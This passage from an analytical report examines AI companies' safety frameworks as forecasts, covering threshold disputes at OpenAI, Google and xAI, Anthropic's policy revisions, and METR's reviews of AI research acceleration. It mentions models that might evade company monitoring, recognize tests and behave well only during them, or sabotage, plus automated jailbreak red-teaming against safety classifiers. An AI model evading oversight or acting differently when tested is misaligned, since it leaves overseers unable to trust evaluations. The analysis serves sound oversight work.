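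For biological weapons, they find the evidence too limited to support any number. For AI research, they drop expected harm and instead propose measuring AI progress, establishing its past trend, and checking whether a new model departs from it. They believe this would cover all three companies' wording.

Their method would make disagreements easier to locate, because two auditors could see that they differ on, say, the success rate. But expected harm is a forecast, and nobody can check it when a company has to decide. An auditor can test much sooner whether a model can break into a particular network. A workable threshold would probably state the ability, with the estimated harm published beside it to justify the level.

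### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists four measures for that level, including safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. Gallagher also cites the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises and has criticized OpenAI over this release.

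In its defense, OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous." It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

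OpenAI's reading has some support. The table's risk column mentions long-range autonomy because an autonomous model with strong cyber skills might evade the company's monitoring. If this is the reason for the safeguards, a model without such autonomy may not need them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online summary of the 2025 text, also lists this requirement followed by "probably", so at least one careful reader was unsure about it.

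The critics still have the better case. The safeguards column, which lists what OpenAI has to do, includes no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any area. If the requirement applied only to models with an ability OpenAI can't measure, it would be hard to trigger.

OpenAI would have prevented the argument by defining "large-scale" and adding one clause, either "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or "only if it does." The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and applied it to its own product, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

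Google had a similar problem with the word "material" in the same month. Its framework promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance." According to Gallagher, Google then updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. There is no agreed minimum for a "material" increase, but most readers would probably consider a near tripling of the score material.

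A threshold with an exact number can still be disputed if it is unclear which models it covers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

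In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework.

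On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at Critical. In *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported its release as GPT-6 Astra three days later. The 2025 framework had defined the Critical threshold but no safeguards for it, and required the company to halt further development until it had specified some.

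In the September announcement, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step." The original wording, "without human intervention," is stricter, since a person can intervene occasionally without guiding each step. The paraphrase also leaves out "of all severity levels." OpenAI may only have wanted plainer English, but anyone judging whether the threshold has been met would need to know which version applies.

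OpenAI also promised in August to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations on testing Astra. Suppose an outside tester gives a model one simulated company network to attack, and the model breaks in. The result would bear on some parts of OpenAI's wording more than others:

| Part of the threshold | What the break-in would show |
|---|---|
| Hardened targets | Depends on how well the tester protected the network, and whether anyone was defending it |
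| Many real-world critical systems | Little, because the tester used one simulated network |
| No human intervention | Satisfied if the tester gave no hints |
| An end-to-end attack | Satisfied if the model started with no special access |
| Novel strategies | Depends on whether the model did more than repeat known methods |

Such a test could therefore give good evidence that a model can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, but only weak evidence that it can exploit "many" real-world critical systems. Either ability is enough for a model to count as Critical. The tester would also need a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI's framework calls for in its own tests.

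The tester could learn more by giving the same network to GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that OpenAI rated High but not Critical. If both models broke in, the test could not be used to distinguish the two levels. If only Astra did, the result would be consistent with OpenAI's ratings, though two models are a very small sample. Outside tests would be most valuable when a company declares a model below a threshold, because the company has a reason to prefer that answer.

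### The case for looser wording

Anthropic argues from experience that no one can deliver the precision that exact thresholds imply. When it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." The company supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the ambiguity about biological weapons, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If Anthropic had fixed a score in advance, it would have committed itself to a test that might measure the wrong thing.

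Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by setting safeguard requirements that were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

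Instead, the company now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and promises to publish its own risk assessment every three to six months. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when a conclusion carries a lighter penalty. A looser standard is also harder to game, because it doesn't give companies an exact score to aim for. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released another model that scored 49% on the honesty test, just inside its limit of 50%, though that may be a coincidence.

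Critics reply that flexibility helps the company much more than the people who have to rely on it. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise if the company never stated how much risk it would accept. They also note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's openness to a promise it would not have kept, but they object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

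Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, and points to financial accounting. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She thinks auditors alone would not be enough, because a company can easily pass an audit if the rules require very little. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

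Karnofsky's point about pressure is a good reason to change what happens at a threshold, or to let someone else do the measuring, but a poor reason to define the threshold loosely. If the meaning of "significantly help" is unclear, a company that wants to conclude its model is harmless can do so more easily, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Anthropic also has less to lose from an exact definition now that it has dropped the automatic pause.

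Immature tests don't justify vague definitions either. Doctors can define a fever as 38 degrees even if their thermometers are poor. Anthropic has given figures for money, expertise and damage in its threshold for novel weapons, although testing for that ability is surely no easier than testing whether a model helps a novice make a known weapon. It could define "significantly help" just as precisely and report its test results with wide error bounds.

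## Dates, margins and doubt in the safety frameworks

A verifiable forecast also needs an issue date, a window, error bounds and a rule for unclear cases. AI companies do best on the issue date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are dated, and all but xAI's have a version number. METR found that all twelve companies with a policy explain how they will update it.

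Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and keeps the old ones on its website. A log at the back of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the changes, and for five versions Anthropic also offers a redline, a copy with every change marked.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
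| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A written case instead of fixed tests and a fixed safety margin |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new weapons threshold; two AI-research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | A narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New wording for the AI-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews |
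| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording for the AI-research threshold again; full risk reports for fewer employees |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

### What the dates make checkable

A dated record lets outsiders notice things that a company might not point out. Anthropic calls its stronger set of safeguards ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the security half of ASL-3, which no longer required the company to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

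Anthropic's reason was that the danger came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be right, and the dates don't establish a motive. But they do let readers ask why the standard became easier just before the company had to meet it.

A changelog can also be incomplete. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic dropped an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The changelog entries for versions 2.0 and 2.1 don't mention this. Readers can still find the deletion by comparing the old and new texts, which is a good reason to keep full copies of every version. Redlines would make the comparison easier, but Anthropic's list has none for 2.0 or 3.0, the versions that changed the most.

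Frequent revision makes a commitment less useful as a guide to what Anthropic will do, because the company may change the text before the commitment comes due. Version 1.0 lasted almost thirteen months, while versions 3.0 to 3.3 lasted about a month each. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Three of the four 2026 revisions changed the wording of a threshold, though most of the revisions were small and version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight. Someone who forecast in March that Anthropic would reach its AI-research threshold by December would have had to name the version they meant. They should also have said how the forecast would be resolved if the company stopped measuring against that version, since nobody may be able to resolve it after that.

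Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and they want companies to log each change with a reason. Anthropic mostly gives reasons. It could also promise, say, 60 days' notice before loosening any requirement, except in emergencies.

### The sixfold margin

A company tests a model on a particular day and relies on the result until the next test. According to METR, the frameworks of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA don't cover when or how often to test.

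Anthropic's first policy included an explicit margin for progress between tests, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Anthropic promised to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It would set its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. Even if the next test came as late as the rules allowed, at four times the effective compute, the model would still be a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, below the threshold.

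The margin contained a forecast that a model with six times the effective compute would still be below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions." In one area, it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests designed to establish the margin. The company thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

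| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Every fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| 2.0 | Every fourfold growth, or six months of other improvements | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold, with informal estimates of future progress |
| 3.4 | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra reports on some new models | No fixed number |

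In the same 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. The breach was trivial but clear, because the limit was a number. A broken promise to stay "sufficiently far" from something is much harder to detect. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

How long a sixfold margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. In a worked example in version 3.4, Anthropic assumes that effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate the margin would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last about five months, so a company that tested only every six months could use it up between tests. The fourfold trigger mattered because, at the faster rate, it would prompt a new test after less than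 four months.

The calendar interval between tests also grew longer as AI progress sped up. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, METR's time horizons grew by a factor of about 1.4 between quarterly tests, while at the latest pace they more than triple in six months.

The extra reports in version 3.4 partly make up for this. Anthropic promises a report whenever it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. It also promises one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules would cover many large jumps in ability, but Anthropic decides which jumps are significant.

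Dropping the sixfold figure was reasonable if nobody could back it up, but Anthropic could still have published its rough predictions and checked them later. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy, a company forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed its thresholds. Suppose a company predicts, with 90% probability, that a model with three times the compute will score between 40 and 60% on a biology test. It can check that prediction once it has trained the model. After ten or twenty such predictions, it would have some idea of how wide its margin needs to be. Most of the predictions could be about models well below the threshold, where a mistake does little harm.

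### Forecasting the next tier

In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) call on companies to estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and companies have to explain their assumptions. There should always be a next tier to forecast, because the code also requires at least one that "has not been reached by the model."

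A good answer would satisfy most of the six parts. For example, a company could give a 20% chance of reaching its next biology tier by the end of June 2027, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2029. Companies that sign the code send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the office could score these forecasts. Outsiders could score them only if the company published them.

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) gives a much looser public estimate, considering it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. This forecast can't be proved wrong, because even if nothing of the kind happens by 2030, it might still have been plausible in 2026. It does show that the company was taking the possibility seriously. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026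 Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

### Roadmap goals as forecasts

The same roadmap sets dated goals for Anthropic's safety work. The company describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments." For several, it also states how confident it is of success, which makes those goals forecasts about its own work.

On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Its bug bounty program already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give forbidden answers). Anthropic aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty hunters combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do this. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months early.

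Anthropic set the test, ran it and judged the result. It had said in February that it would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty hunters. The comparison it announced on 19 October worked like this:

1. Anthropic took eight questions from bounties that it had run between 20 April and 11 September. In each, people tried to get past its classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers about biological weapons.
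2. It ran an automated attack system on the same questions against three generations of the filters, making 24 pairs.
3. It compared the system's result in each pair with the best human submission. The system won 23 and tied one.

The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for this. Each question appears three times, so the 24 pairs are not independent, but even if they count as only eight tests, an equally matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. Anthropic has not yet published how it decided which of two jailbreaks was better, though it plans a longer account. The announced comparison also left out chemical weapons, which the original goal covered. The company has probably met its goal, but outsiders can't yet check.

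The result also matters outside the roadmap because, in version 3.4, beating the bounty hunters is one of the safeguards Anthropic plans to have in place at its AI-research threshold.

Anthropic's other early goals had less tidy endings:

| Goal | Confidence | Target | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
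| Start one to three ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Complete "by April 2nd" |
| Publish policy proposals | Not stated | 1 July 2026 | Complete "by July 8th" |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | Moderate overall | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some parts short of the plan |
| Beat the bounty hunters | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October |

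The phrase "by July 8th" leaves unclear whether the company met its 1 July deadline. For the goal on the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, the company had tested its methods less extensively than planned. It had also stopped one routine check of its training data because the check found nothing new. It met one of the two goals with "moderate" confidence and only partly met the other. That result would be unsurprising whether "moderate" meant a 30% or an 80% chance of success.

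Anthropic also moved a deadline. The first phase of a security project, to work out what its systems would look like under extreme security, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, the company postponed it to 30 September, saying that it had reassigned people to more urgent security work. Anthropic's policy is to avoid making goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. An outsider can't tell whether the delay was a sensible change of priorities or a sign of a project in trouble, but can see both deadlines because the old version of the goal is still online.

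An outside judge for two or three of the goals would help address Williams and Freund's objection that Anthropic judges its own progress. Percentage forecasts would also help, although a company can make a forecast about its own work come true by trying harder. That is an advantage for the roadmap, which is meant to make the company try harder.

### Probabilities and measurement error

Collman and colleagues complain that none of the frameworks "make provisions for putting probabilities on anything." They were writing for themselves in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI. They reviewed five frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They don't insist on numbers in the framework itself, but want companies to have a process for estimating four things:

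- the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability
- the chance of failing to detect one
- the chance of being unable to provide adequate safeguards
- the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place.

All five companies have since revised their frameworks, but the complaint still applies to Anthropic's, which in version 3.4 gives no probability of harm and no margin of error for any test. Other companies have numerical thresholds, and xAI and the startup Magic rely heavily on test scores, according to METR. A score without an error range can be misleading. For example, xAI's limit on a test of lying is 50%, and one model scored 49%. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, so the model's true rate could easily have been above the limit.

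The critics also object to how companies describe their test results. Collman and colleagues insert "assessed as" where Google DeepMind writes about models "reaching" a threshold. They think companies often treat a test result as the upper limit of what a model can do, when it shows only a lower limit.

Companies could object that any probability would be a guess, but Collman and colleagues answer that other people can criticize a guess once it is written down. They cite NASA as an organization that publishes its estimates. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been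 right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. The managers' estimate gave false comfort, which supports the companies' objection, but people could later show how wrong it was because the managers had given a number.

Collman and colleagues also suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would look alarming. That may be part of the reason, but Anthropic's admission about its sixfold margin suggests a simpler one, that it didn't know how to calculate the numbers. The natural solution would be to give wide ranges.

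Anthropic does express doubt in words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as "very unlikely" that severe misalignment runs throughout the company's models without anyone knowing. The report gives four arguments for this, two supporting the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely." In November the company judged that its newest released model had not met the AI-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner).

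Sherman Kent's colleagues showed how differently readers can interpret such words, and combining them adds another problem. Suppose that each of the four arguments alone would lower an even chance of misalignment to 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 against. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply to 256 to 1 against, and the chance falls to 0.4%. If all four would fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognizes tests and behaves well during them, the chance stays at 20%. Some people would call 20% "unlikely" but few would call it "very unlikely," so the claim depends on how independent the arguments are. If Anthropic gave a number for each argument and one for the conclusion, readers could work out how much independence it had assumed.

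### When nobody can rule it out

The frameworks have one fairly good rule for unclear cases, which is that a company should treat a model as having reached a threshold unless it can show otherwise. From version 2.0 of its framework on, Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below its thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. The safeguards included the filters that the bounty hunters later attacked, tighter security, and controls on who could get exemptions.

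OpenAI followed the same rule when it restricted internal work on Astra in August 2026.

Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the company, which has the most power to reduce it, and nobody has to wait for a perfect experiment. But "rule out" needs a number, just as "significantly help" does. Suppose 30 novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with a model's help, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 10%, this would happen only 4% of the time, so the trial is good evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were 1%, it would happen 74% of the time. To rule out 1% just as firmly, the company would need a little over 300 novices, all failing.

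Once the safeguards are on, the company also has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. OpenAI soon settled the question about Astra, but Anthropic's question about weapons stayed open. A forecaster would therefore do better to ask whether Anthropic will activate ASL-3 by a certain date, which has a public answer, than whether a model will cross the threshold by then.

The rule became hard to apply in February 2026, when Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that it had not, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned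 models. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to the doubt, because the public got much of the required analysis without a ruling on the threshold. Version 3.0 replaced the whole system two weeks later.

In the current policy, what happens in an unclear case depends on the wording of each threshold or commitment:

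| Threshold or commitment | What has to be true | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, under version 2.2 | Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | The safeguards apply |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI, version 3.4 | It is "plausible" that the AI could do it | The threshold is probably met |
| AI research, version 3.4 | Anthropic determines that the threshold is met | The threshold is not met |
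| Delaying AI development when in the lead, version 3.4 | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model | No duty to delay |

Under the 2025 rule, doubt led to action, but in the last two rows it leaves the company free to continue. There is a case for this in the last row, since Anthropic argues that pausing while less careful competitors carry on could make the world less safe. But Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, so the duty to delay may never apply.

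thezvi makes a broader complaint about the current policy, that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. A positive case is only as demanding as the person who grades it, and that was also true in 2025. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where nothing in the policy requires it, but no outsider could show that it had failed to consider something.

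## A threshold met by expectation: Anthropic in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety framework's AI-research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The disclosure was therefore partly a forecast, although Anthropic presented it as a finding.

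### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's older threshold was for AI that could fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work. In February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the possibility was getting hard to rule out. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so it based the decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

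METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey on several grounds, including its answer options. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so even unanimous answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

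Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Because Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, the follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But the survey's wording may have influenced people, because the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see."

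METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

Two of METR's other criticisms became more important later in the year. METR said that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if AI ran every experiment while people chose the direction. It also said that Anthropic needed leading indicators, such as measures of algorithmic efficiency, to detect a change in pace early.

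### Three definitions in five months

Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold on 24 February. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company would consider the new threshold met once it determined that a model could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which AI systems improve or that it doubles the productivity of the researchers who improve them. These can be very different, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, doubling their productivity makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and they would have to become four times as productive to double it. If the threshold refers to productivity, a company could therefore meet it long before the pace of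 progress doubles.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarified that the threshold refers to doubling the pace of progress. In a footnote's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so doubling the pace means growing about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

The April version also changed other parts of the definition, and Anthropic revised it again in July:

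| Version | What has to happen | Compared with | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | Anthropic determines that a model could fit two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 (April) | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause | The pace it would expect without significant AI help | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration |
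| 3.4 (July) | The same | That pace, and also the fastest extended pace it has observed without significant AI help | It "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration |

Since April, Anthropic has also counted the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic described the April edits as minor on its policy page but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. The words "observe or expect" were arguably the most substantive change. The February wording most naturally refers to a model that exists, whereas under the April wording the company could meet the threshold by expecting a faster pace.

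The new comparison was also harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving now without AI's help. People can look up how fast it improved from 2018 to 2024, once they agree on a measure. The July version partly fixes this by adding a pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models. Outsiders would still need to know which generations Anthropic chose and why it thought AI's help in those years was not "significant."

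Anthropic explained the July change with a case that had come up in discussion. Progress might be steady or slowing overall, yet still much faster than it would be without AI. The company decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The last row of this example shows such a case, with progress in arbitrary units per year:

| | Expected without AI | Fastest extended pace without AI | Actual pace | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
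|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceleration | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier fast period | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | Yes | No, 2.6 needed |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No, 2 needed |

The reasoning is sensible, but both July changes made the threshold harder to meet, and they took effect one week before Anthropic next assessed its models. In the changelog, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

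### Slightly less than two

That assessment appeared on 14 August in Anthropic's second risk report, which describes its models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. But ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day, found Anthropic less confident than before, since models had saturated its best task-based tests.

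In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration shown by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2." The company was fairly sure that AI had not caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had played an important part in keeping the faster trend going.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

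"Less than a factor of 2" is a true description of 1.97, but readers of the public version could not tell that the estimate was so close to the threshold. Anthropic published no margin of error, so suppose, for illustration, that the figure was good to within a factor of 1.3 either way, with 95% probability. If the error followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 45%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat, but the public version would still have presented a nearly even chance as a definite no.

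METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

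Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. That could mean they saw a 10% chance that it had, or a 45% chance. At either probability, the threshold would be unmet under the current policy, but it would probably have counted as met under the 2025 rule, where doubt counted against the company.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

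On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was moving by October. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models' scores, but did not try those models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

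Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for the acceleration since October 2025:

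| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range from other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Main analysis, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | Near 1.3, or near 3 |

As with METR's time horizons, the 95% interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that METR found most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's early scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

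METR asked staff a different question in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 shows how much the ambiguity that Anthropic removed in April mattered. On the productivity reading, these employees' answers would have put the company far past the threshold.

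METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. METR compared the current pace with the actual pace before October 2025, while the policy asks for a comparison with the pace expected without AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one. AI would then be making progress

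1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

times as fast as it would otherwise be. By this calculation, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it, which is close to the top of METR's interval.

Others could reasonably calculate this differently and reach a different answer, because the policy names no index, no starting date and no way to separate AI's contribution from everything else. AI may already have been helping before October 2025, which would make its full contribution larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra, who works at METR. She read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

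METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much."

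### Three filings and a system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing this in the United States has to publish a prospectus that describes its main risks, and it files an amended version whenever the text changes. Zinner compared three versions of the paragraph about AI research:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
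| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
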